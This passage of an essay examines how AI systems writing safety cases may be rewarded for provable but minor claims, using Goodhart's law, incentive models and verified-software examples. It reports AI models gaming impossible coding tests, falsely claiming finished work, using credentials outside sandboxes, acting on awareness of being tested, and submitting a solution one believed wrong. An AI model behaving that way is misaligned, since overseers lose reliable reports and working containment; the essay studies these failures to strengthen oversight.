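# Why AI-written safety arguments may prove what is easy to check instead of what matters

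## Safety cases that combine proofs with informal evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or an internal reviewer decides whether to accept it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the people who know the system work out how to meet them and must show that they have done so.

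A safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger that an official review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation. Industries have mostly adopted them because they look sensible.

AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and they use AI systems to produce some of the evidence. Even without any intention to deceive, an AI system rewarded for claims that pass a check may supply many true claims that hardly matter and little support for the important ones. The risk looks greatest in a mixed argument, a safety case in which some claims rest on formal proofs and others on tests, experiments or judgement. The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from mathematics and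 program verification, where people have examined what AI-written proofs prove.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose an AI company uses an AI research assistant to run experiments and write reports. Some of the reports concern safeguards, and engineers use them to decide which safeguards to install. The *top claim*, the statement about safety that the whole argument has to support, is that the reports do not mislead the engineers who rely on them.

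Nobody can check that directly, so the author of the safety case breaks it into subclaims:

- **C1:** every number in a report matches the experiment log.
- **C2:** the report leaves out no unfavourable run.
- **C3:** the wording does not overstate the results.
- **C4:** engineers read the report as intended.

Each subclaim needs its own evidence. The author can offer a formal proof for C1. For C2, she might compare the report with the computing cluster's own job records, and for C3, she might ask experts to read the report alongside the log and rate the report's wording. C4 needs something like a comprehension test, in which engineers read a report and then answer questions about its findings.

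A *side-claim* is the stated reason why a piece of evidence, or a set of subclaims, supports the claim above it. Here the main side-claim is that a report with correct numbers, no missing bad runs, no overstatement and no misreading cannot mislead anyone. This is false if the experiment itself was poor, even though it sounds almost true by definition. For example, a report can honestly describe testing a safeguard with attacks that no real attacker would try. The comprehension test also needs a side-claim, that the engineers who took it resemble the busy engineers who will skim the report.

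The badly designed experiment is an example of a *defeater*, a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Here it would undermine the step from the four subclaims to the top claim. A different defeater would undermine the evidence for C2: the assistant may have run some jobs on a machine that the cluster doesn't record. A reviewer who finds a report that calls a one-point change "substantial" has a defeater for C3 itself. The author can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or state that the doubt remains.

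A full safety case for an advanced AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages, according to Anthropic's sketches of such arguments, so engineers usually draw the structure as a diagram. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), one of two common notations, has separate nodes for claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Engineers use the argument node to explain how the items below it support the claim above, and they attach the side-claim to that node.

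Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, a circle holds an item of evidence, called a "solution", and other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. The content of a CAE side-claim usually goes in a GSN justification. Habli and colleagues draw their argument for AI systems in GSN.

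Both diagrams show which evidence is meant to support which claim, but not how much each subclaim matters. On a GSN chart, for example, C1 and C2 are rectangles of the same size.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Of the four subclaims, only C1 suits formal proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the reader doesn't have to follow it or trust whoever wrote it, and very few other kinds of evidence come close to that.

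The guarantee is conditional, though. The kernel has established that the specification $S$ (the formal statement being proved) follows from the assumptions $A$. It has not established that $A$ is true of the real system or that $S$ captures what people care about. A standard teaching example is a program that sorts lists. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is in order, and the proof is easy. Someone forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof will not reveal this omission, because the proof contains no error.

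In its sketches, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible", but says the safety argument should still be clear and checkable.

For the research assistant, a specification of C1 might go like this. Let $N(r)$ be the set of labelled numbers in a report $r$, and let $L$ be the log. Then C1 holds when

$$\forall n \in N(r)\ \exists e \in L:\ \text{label}(n)=\text{label}(e)\ \text{and}\ \text{value}(n)=\text{value}(e).$$

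In words: for every number in the report there is a log entry with the same label and the same value. A programmer can write a checker that compares reports with logs, and prove that it passes a report only if this formula is true. (The proof assumes that the log is an accurate record of the experiments, and that the checker finds every number in the report, including the ones inside charts.)

The formula covers only the numbers in the report, so runs left out of the report don't affect whether it passes. If a report $r$ passes and the assistant then deletes a row of results to get $r'$, every number in $r'$ was already in $r$, so $r'$ passes too. Deleting results can therefore never make a passing report fail C1, and a report with no numbers passes trivially.

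### A report that passes the check and misleads

Suppose the assistant now tests a filter that should reduce a model's harmful answers. Without the filter, the model answers harmfully on 10% of the test questions. The assistant trains eight copies of the model with the filter, identical except for their random starting points, and their harmful-answer rates are 10%, 11%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 10%, 6% and 5%. The average is about 9.1%, which would be hard to tell apart from no effect.

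The report gives the 10% baseline and the two runs at 6% and 5%, and concludes that the filter "nearly halves harmful answers". All three numbers match the log. C1 is true and has a machine-checked proof, but an engineer who installs the filter because of this report gets almost no benefit. The assistant may have meant no harm and set aside six runs as unsuccessful configurations, as human researchers also do.

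The checker cannot assess "nearly halves" because the phrase contains no numeral. The most useful figure, the 9.1% average, would fail C1 as specified above because no log entry holds that value. Until someone extends the specification to cover calculated figures, the check gives an assistant a small incentive to leave the average out.

Putting all eight runs back fixes C2, but the report still isn't safe to rely on. The summary could read that the filter "can nearly halve harmful answers", which is true of two runs but misleading about the other six, so C3 would fail. Even with that wording corrected, C4 would fail if an engineer assumed that "harmful answers" covers every language the product supports, because all the test questions were in English.

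A formal specification could capture part of C2 by requiring that every run in the log appear in the report, but it wouldn't cover runs outside the log or determine which runs bear on the question. C4 could be tested by experiment. C3 is harder to check, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence overstates a result, and there may be no further fact to settle it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks as lying on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Proving a theorem is crisp because success is verifiable and experts agree about it, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

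C1 is a measurable proxy for honest reporting, which nobody can measure directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

### A published sketch with mathematics at its centre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mixed argument for a system rather like the imaginary research assistant. Its details are also hypothetical. An AI agent does research inside an AI company, in an offline datacentre, and after a fixed period (12 hours, say) sends back something like a research paper. The sketch is concerned with deliberate sabotage through false results rather than careless reporting, but it uses mathematics and other evidence in much the same roles.

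The company in the sketch trains the agent through debate. One AI system argues for an answer by breaking it into subclaims, another assigns probabilities to those subclaims, and the rewards depend on human judgement, real or simulated. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which each debater is playing close to its best strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
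3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Theory supports Claim 2 the most, but even there the bound depends on human input rewarding correct answers reliably enough, which is an empirical question about people. Claim 1 needs evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would have earned it more reward, and Buhl and colleagues write that they do not currently know how to get such evidence. Claim 4 depends on the datacentre being secure and the stakes being low.

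A setting is "low-stakes" when $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at risk, where $\rho$ is a bound on the damage from any single decision and $k$ is the delay before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall against an aligned system over $T$ time steps can stay within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$, so a deployment a hundred times as long raises the bound only tenfold. This result is useful but depends on a very strong assumption, because getting a training objective that rewards the right thing is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

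A complete proof of claim 2 would be a real advance, but it would leave claims 1 and 4 as uncertain as before. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch.

### Who asks for safety cases, and who produces the evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think the systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, report that by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents.

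OpenAI went further after its AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

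In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about "the enumeration pattern", by which he seems to mean that a list of known risks leaves out the ones nobody thought of.

By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, according to a company announcement that *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reproduces the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not incentivise subversion,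 strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. None of these claims seems suited to formal proof. They also depend on each other, since a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards every time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A proxy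 for capability would therefore help determine when a company has to show its safeguards.

AI systems already supply part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it trains and tests models. The results help OpenAI judge whether containment works. Its September guidelines also suggest using AI agents alongside human reviewers to clean up training data. In these descriptions, OpenAI does not quantify how much of the safety work AI systems do.

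Bowkis and colleagues argue that such automation could yield convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without sabotage, and they expect the share to grow. In their projection, agents first build test environments and monitor other models while people choose the research directions and assemble the overall assessment. Later, the agents also propose the research directions and metrics, and increasingly assemble the assessments (researchers have already built tools that draft safety cases). The human researchers end up in roughly the position of a funding body reading the results of a grant.

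## Why rewards for checkable claims pull effort away from important ones

A reviewer who cannot check everything in a safety case will tend to reward the parts she can check. If an AI system wrote the case and her verdict feeds into its training, the system learns to include more of what she can check. The reasons to expect trouble are mostly theoretical, but AI developers have measured how their models behave when a task has no honest solution, which is a related problem.

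### Training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues build their argument on the difference between crisp and fuzzy research tasks. Some fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus in a photograph, cause no difficulty. Few people could write down exact rules for it, but people do it reliably, so their approval is a good signal to train on. *Hard-to-supervise tasks* cause difficulty because they have no clear test of success and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light travels through an invisible "aether", and they gave the idea up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

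Alignment research, which studies whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, contains many such tasks. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark and try again. They can't safely do the same for alignment, because the direct test would be to deploy an advanced system where it could cause serious harm. So they measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or results on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on the proxy implies about the real system, and people may not notice a wrong judgement until it is too late.

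Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to the reviewer. Work that passes review is mostly right when the task is easy to check, but it may not be when the task is hard to supervise, and the errors that survive training are the ones reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues, who call this optimisation pressure, argue that it happens but report no experiment of their own.

Training can concentrate an author's errors in the kind that reviewers rarely catch. Suppose an author makes 100 errors in a batch of safety cases. Fifty are false statements, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other fifty are true statements that matter much less to safety than the text implies, and reviewers catch only 10% of those. Training penalises every error the reviewers catch. If it reduces each kind of error in proportion to the share caught, the false statements drop from 50 to 5 and the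 overrated true ones from 50 to 45, so the overrated statements make up 90% of the remaining errors.

Reviewers used to find 50 errors and now find 9, so the work looks about 80% better. But the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41, and nearly all of those 41 are true statements that matter less than they seem to.

Still, 41 errors is fewer than 50, so concentration alone doesn't make the safety cases worse than they were before training. It does make the reviewers' findings a poor guide to quality. The total number of unnoticed errors could rise if the AI system wrote far more documents than people did, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, because hurried reviewers would then miss more. It could also rise if the system moved effort from the important claims to the ones that earn approval.

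### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. They do not all apply equally to an author choosing what to prove.

Random error in scoring is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If a reviewer's score is the true quality of a safety case plus a random error, the case with the highest score probably scored well partly by luck. If quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, a case that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better than average. An author who drafts twenty arguments and keeps the one with the highest score will run into this effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids it. The effect is fairly mild, though, because in this simple model a higher score still means higher expected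 quality.

*Extremal* Goodhart is more worrying here. A measure can work well within the range people have observed and fail outside it. When a proof took a specialist weeks, a team would probably have proved only the claims that were worth that time, so the number of proofs in a safety case may have been some guide to its quality. An AI system that can write hundreds of proofs in a day pushes the count far outside that range.

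*Causal* Goodhart arises when the people in charge act on the measure itself. Suppose a company notices that its careful teams tend to include proofs, and then requires every team to include ten. Proofs used to be a sign of care, but now careless teams have ten too. Whoever wrote the rule made the mistake, and an author who obeys it has not necessarily chosen badly.

The last form, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves a second party with goals of its own. Some of these cases are deliberate exploitation, which is a different problem. Others are "cobra effects", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In these cases the incentive itself reshapes what the agent is trying to do. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

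$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R,$$

where $G_{A_0}$ is the agent's goal before the incentive, $M_R$ is the regulator's measure, and $G_{A_R}$ is the goal the agent ends up with.

Breeding cobras interferes with what the officials were counting. An agent can also interfere with nothing and select harder on the measure, which makes the regressional and extremal effects worse. That seems to best describe an AI author that picks, from all the true claims it could make, the ones most likely to pass, which it can do without wanting to mislead anyone.

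### A model with two kinds of effort

Economists had studied the same problem in human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing. In reply to the standard theory of pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when a job has several parts, incentives affect how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work.

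An invented example based on their model shows what this means for an author of safety cases. Let $e_1$ be the effort the author puts into claims it can prove, and $e_2$ the effort put into the claims that matter most for safety. The company gets a true value of $e_1 + 3e_2$, so a unit of effort on the important claims is worth three times as much. The reviewer finds proofs easier to credit, so she gives a score of $3e_1 + e_2$. Effort uses time and computing power worth $(e_1^2 + e_2^2)/2$.

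The author maximises score minus cost. Another unit of $e_1$ adds 3 to the score and $e_1$ to the cost, so the author stops at $e_1 = 3$. By the same reasoning, it stops at $e_2 = 1$. If it maximised true value minus cost, it would choose $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 3$.

| Effort $(e_1, e_2)$ | Reviewer's score | True value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the author's choice | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
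| (1, 3), the best choice | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Both documents took the same effort to produce. The worse one scores 10 and the better one scores 6, so a reviewer who compared them by score would send the better one back.

The author still puts some effort into the important claims because, under this cost function, the first bit of each kind of effort costs almost nothing. That assumption may be too optimistic. Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis treats attention as a single pool that the worker can direct anywhere, so cost depends only on total effort: $(e_1 + e_2)^2/2$. The next unit of effort then costs the same wherever it goes but earns three times as much on provable claims, so the author chooses (3, 0), with no effort on the important claims. True value is 3 and cost is 4.5, for a net value of −1.5, so the company would have been better off without the document. If the author had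 put all three units into the important claims, net value would have been 4.5.

It's hard to say which cost function better describes an AI system. A fixed budget of computing time looks like a single pool. But an AI system that has written fifty proofs about one program may have little left to prove, which would push it towards other work.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper in the philosophy of decision-making, examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose a measure omits some features of the world, and improving any feature takes limited resources. Then maximising the measure eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on it could have gone to a measured feature instead. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications.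 Its research improves at first, but then it floods journals with variations of the same paper.

The theorem describes where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a company might see a long period of real improvement first. In the single-pool example above, the important claims fell to zero even though the reviewer gave them some credit, because provable claims always earned more.

### Why a weaker reward can do better

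If the reviewer can't fix her score, the company can make it count for less. Multiply the reward by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. With separate costs the author picks $e_1 = 3s$ and $e_2 = s$, and the net value is

$$6s - 5s^2.$$

This is 1 at full strength ($s = 1$) and peaks at 1.8 when $s = 0.6$. The author still favours the wrong claims by three to one but wastes less effort on them.

With a single pool of effort, the net value is $3s - 4.5s^2$. The company gets the highest net value, 0.5, by setting $s = 1/3$, and any reward stronger than $s = 2/3$ is worse than no reward.

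Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best reward for a measured result can be zero. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and that they don't mind how they divide this work, so they will follow the employer's wishes. Suppose the author in the example will do one unit of work without extra pay and needs to be paid only for effort beyond that. If the score earns no reward, the company can ask the author to spend that unit on the important claims, and it gets a net value of 3. Any reward for the score, however small, moves all the effort to provable claims. Net value drops to just over 1, and even the best-chosen reward raises it only to 1.5.

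Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with home remodelling. A homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. They prove that if a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract in their model pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. They note that clauses rewarding timely completion are uncommon in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where they think buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

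An AI system has no wage, but the closest equivalent to a fixed wage would be to keep the reviewer's score out of training altogether and instruct the system to work on whatever matters most. A milder version would train on the score for a while and then stop. Both approaches depend on the system following the instruction when nothing rewards it for doing so. Holmstrom and Milgrom can assume that an indifferent worker will follow such an instruction. Whether an AI system does would depend on habits formed in earlier training, which may themselves have come from rewards for passing checks.

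Neth considers a similar strategy called "chill optimization", which means improving the measure until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better measure. This requires only a sense of whether true value is going up or down, and Neth finds it plausible for public policy. It looks harder for safety cases. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error, so the signal to stop might come after the damage.

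### How often models game checks on impossible tasks

Developers publish some relevant measurements in system cards, the documents where they report how they tested a model. In one kind of evaluation, they give a model a coding task that has no honest solution and count how often it tries to make the tests pass anyway, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

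The most recent figures come from a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

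For coding tasks that are actually impossible, Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card and an Anthropic one, both from the first half of 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an independent summary, gives Anthropic's figures for two slightly earlier models.

| Model, newest first | What the developer counted | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Used items outside the sandbox | 3.1% | Help Net Security |
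| Claude Opus 5.5 | Used items outside the sandbox | 3.3% | Help Net Security |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Used items outside the sandbox | 21% | Help Net Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Used items outside the sandbox | 39% | Help Net Security |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task | 29% | Bowkis and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tried to cheat on an impossible coding task | 45% | Bowkis and colleagues |
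| Claude Mythos Preview | Tried to cheat on an impossible coding task | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to cheat on an impossible coding task | 45% | *Reward Hacking* |

The tests differ, so the column of rates does not show a single trend. Within the sandbox test, the improvement over a few months is large. Rates also fell when Anthropic told the models not to cheat on the impossible coding tasks, from 37.5% to 20% for Mythos Preview and from 45% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, however, Opus 4.6 had a higher rate with the same kind of instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

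The recent rates may be low partly because the models suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's examination of the models' internal activity during its behavioural audit, which is separate from the sandbox test. Anthropic linked a concrete choice by the model to its awareness of being tested in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic has also broadened its tests to include more impossible tasks, and it concedes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing "still has limits".

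The developers reported all of these numbers themselves, and the numbers can be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the results for impossible tasks in its system card for Claude Opus 4. It had published the correct results a month earlier in an addendum for the next model.

These rates are probably weaker evidence about AI systems writing safety cases than they seem. They could overstate the problem, because cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task, whereas a system writing a safety case can usually do some honest work. But a count of cheating would miss a system that proves minor claims and neglects major ones, since doing so breaks no rule.

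A transcript that Anthropic published comes closer to the behaviour in question. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, pointed it out to a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant. In the transcript, Claude Opus 4 was working on a difficult theorem, concluded in its private notes that the theorem could not be true, and produced a superficially reasonable solution anyway. A hurried human reader might have accepted that solution, although a proof assistant would have rejected it.

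The other is more recent and concerns importance directly. As part of its tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work on hard biology problems with Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model cited papers with "only shallow contextual relevance" and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was poorly calibrated about the relative importance of technical details. Nobody was scoring proofs in this exercise, and the cause may have been poor judgement unrelated to rewards. If so, correcting the rewards wouldn't be enough to get good safety cases, because an AI has to recognise the important claims before it can work on them.

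### When the pull is weak

The model's bad result follows from three assumptions: the author decides where effort goes, the reviewer's score has the wrong weights, and effort on one kind of claim leaves less for the other. A company can try to change any of them.

The company can choose the claims itself rather than let the author choose them. For the AI research assistant in the earlier example, a person could write the four subclaims and require evidence for each, so that a proof about the numbers couldn't make up for a lack of evidence about missing runs. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers can use such restrictions in place of rewards when they cannot measure performance well. Suppose the company gives credit for only one unit of proofs. With separate costs, the author now chooses (1, 1), and net value rises from 1 to 3. With a single pool of effort, it chooses (1, 0), and net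 value rises from −1.5 to 0.5, but the author still puts no effort into the important claims.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design suggest a more thorough remedy. In their model, an employer does best by giving one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another worker the remaining tasks and weaker incentives, even if the two workers are identical. A company could do this by training one AI system with strong rewards for proving the statements it receives, and leaving the choice of statements to a person or to a second system that is not rewarded when a proof succeeds.

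Even when the list of claims is fixed, the author still has a lot to decide. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system attacks another to find its weaknesses. Even in this seemingly well-defined task, the attacking system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret and present the results. If AI systems come to invent the metrics too, a flaw in one metric would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

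Changing the reviewer's weights works well when the two kinds of effort have separate costs. If she scores both equally, at $2e_1 + 2e_2$, the author picks (2, 2) and net value rises to 4, close to the maximum of 5. When both kinds draw on a single pool, the result is fragile. At exactly equal weights, every division of the same total effort gives the author the same payoff, so it may follow an instruction to work on the important claims. But if the reviewer slips to 2.1 for provable claims and 1.9 for important ones, she gets a document containing only proofs, with a net value slightly below zero.

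The reviewer also has to know which claims are important. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about how far an experiment on one model bears on the safety of another, which is one reason they have doubts about using debate to supervise such work. If the reviewer rewards whatever sounds relevant, the author has a new proxy to aim at. But the reviewer doesn't need to be right every time for the change to help. In the example with separate costs, getting the weights halfway right recovers three quarters of the lost value.

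The remaining assumption is that proofs compete with other work, and they may not. An author that has proved that every number in a report matches the log doesn't have to recheck the numbers, and it can spend the time looking for missing runs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this. If only the first task is measurable, and the worker does some of both, the best reward per unit of the measured task is

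$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy ($\sigma_1^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$).

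The best reward for the measurable task depends most on the sign of $C_{12}$. When the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best reward is lower, possibly negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best reward is higher.

Subtracting $e_1e_2/2$ from the separate-cost function in the example means that more of one kind of effort lowers the marginal cost of the other. Under the reviewer's original, badly weighted score, the author now chooses about (4.7, 3.3). Net value is 6 out of a possible 8.7, compared with 1 out of 5 before. The author still puts too much effort into provable claims, but loses a much smaller share of the possible value.

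Whether a proof helps with the important claims or takes effort away from them probably depends on what it proves. A proof that a checker works can save hours of reading, but a proof of some side property of the code may save none. Proofs can also add to reviewers' work. If fifty proofs arrive, each with an explanation of why it is important, the reviewer has more to judge than before.

The quality of a company's existing safety cases also affects how much it could lose. Neth gives an example in which the true value is the sum of two features, $x$ and $y$, under the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising $x$ alone brings $y$ to zero and $x$, and therefore the total, to about 4.25. That is a clear loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Rewarding proofs could likewise improve the safety cases of a company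 that had hardly any evidence, and damage those of a company that had been covering the important claims reasonably well.

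## How an argument moves from the claim that matters to one that can be proved

An AI author that gets more credit for proofs still has to connect them to the top claim. It can do this without writing anything false, by changing what the sentences are about partway through. The safety case then opens with the claim the company cares about and ends with a different one that a proof assistant will accept.

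There are at least six ways an argument can replace the claim that matters with one that can be proved. The imaginary research assistant, whose reports must not mislead the engineers who rely on them, can illustrate all six. These examples are invented, but people made similar substitutions in real safety cases and program proofs long before AI systems could write either.

### Weakening the property

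Suppose the safety case reads: "A report should not mislead the engineers who read it. We call a report *faithful* if every number in it matches the log. We have proved that every report that passes the checker is faithful." The first sentence states a goal, the second defines a term, and the third states a theorem. Nothing is wrong with any of them, but a reader of the third will probably take "faithful" in its ordinary sense and conclude that reports that pass the checker don't mislead, which nobody has proved.

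The report on the filter, which gave two good runs out of eight, is faithful by this definition. A reviewer can catch this change of claim by replacing each defined word with its definition and asking whether a report could satisfy the new sentence and still mislead.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three programs that run on several computers at once. All three had machine-checked proofs of correctness. One of them, IronFleet, carried out a request only once even if the network delivered it twice. Without this protection, a request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet's specification didn't require the protection, so when the researchers switched it off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification.

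IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They had set out to prove that the system was "linearizable", which, as they understood the term, doesn't cover duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues replied that people who build on such a system generally expect protection against them, however the term is defined.

### Moving the difficulty into an assumption

C2, the subclaim that the report leaves out no unfavourable run, is hard to prove. Let $R$ be the set of runs the assistant carried out, $L$ the runs in the log, and $P$ the runs in the report. An author can build a checker that passes a report only if $L \subseteq P$, and then assume that $R \subseteq L$:

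$$R \subseteq L \ \text{ and } \ L \subseteq P \ \Rightarrow\ R \subseteq P.$$

In the safety case this becomes "Assuming that the log is complete, the report leaves out no run." This sentence is true and can be proved in one line, but it assumes the hard part of C2, which is that the log is complete.

When a theorem depends on a short condition, a reader may have forgotten the condition by the time she reaches the summary. She should ask whether the condition is any easier to establish than the conclusion. If it isn't, the proof has done little to establish the conclusion, and she needs to know who checked the condition and how.

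Verdi, the second program in the study by Fonseca and colleagues, also depended on a complete log. Its developers assumed that every entry on disk was whole, but operating systems don't guarantee this when a server crashes while writing one. A half-written entry made the server crash again each time it tried to restart.

The developers of the third program, Chapar, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the resulting bugs, the developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties they specified. That was true, but a single lost message could still prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update.

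Chapar's developers had at least written the assumption down. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that assumptions are often implicit in existing safety cases. A reviewer may then have to work out what they are before questioning them.

### Narrowing the scope

It is much easier to prove that a checker finds every number if all the reports follow one template. So the author writes, "For every report in the standard template, all numbers match the log."

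Suppose the assistant wrote 200 reports last quarter and 150 used the template, so the proof covers 75% of the reports. The other 50 contain charts or unusual layouts, perhaps because they describe new kinds of safeguard. If engineers base most of their difficult decisions on those 50, the proof covers far less than 75% of the risk.

A hurried reader will notice the words "every" and "all". She should ask what falls outside the scope, and whether the author left it out because it was harmless or because it was hard to prove.

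A company can sometimes make a narrow claim sufficient by enforcing the limit. For example, it could block the release of any report that doesn't use the template. IronFleet's developers did something like this. They limited the size of the data the program handles, which let them prove that their messages always fit into a single network packet. Verdi's developers assumed instead that packets had no size limit, so a server that had fallen about 2,500 requests behind could stop a healthy server from responding to its users.

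### Proving something about a model

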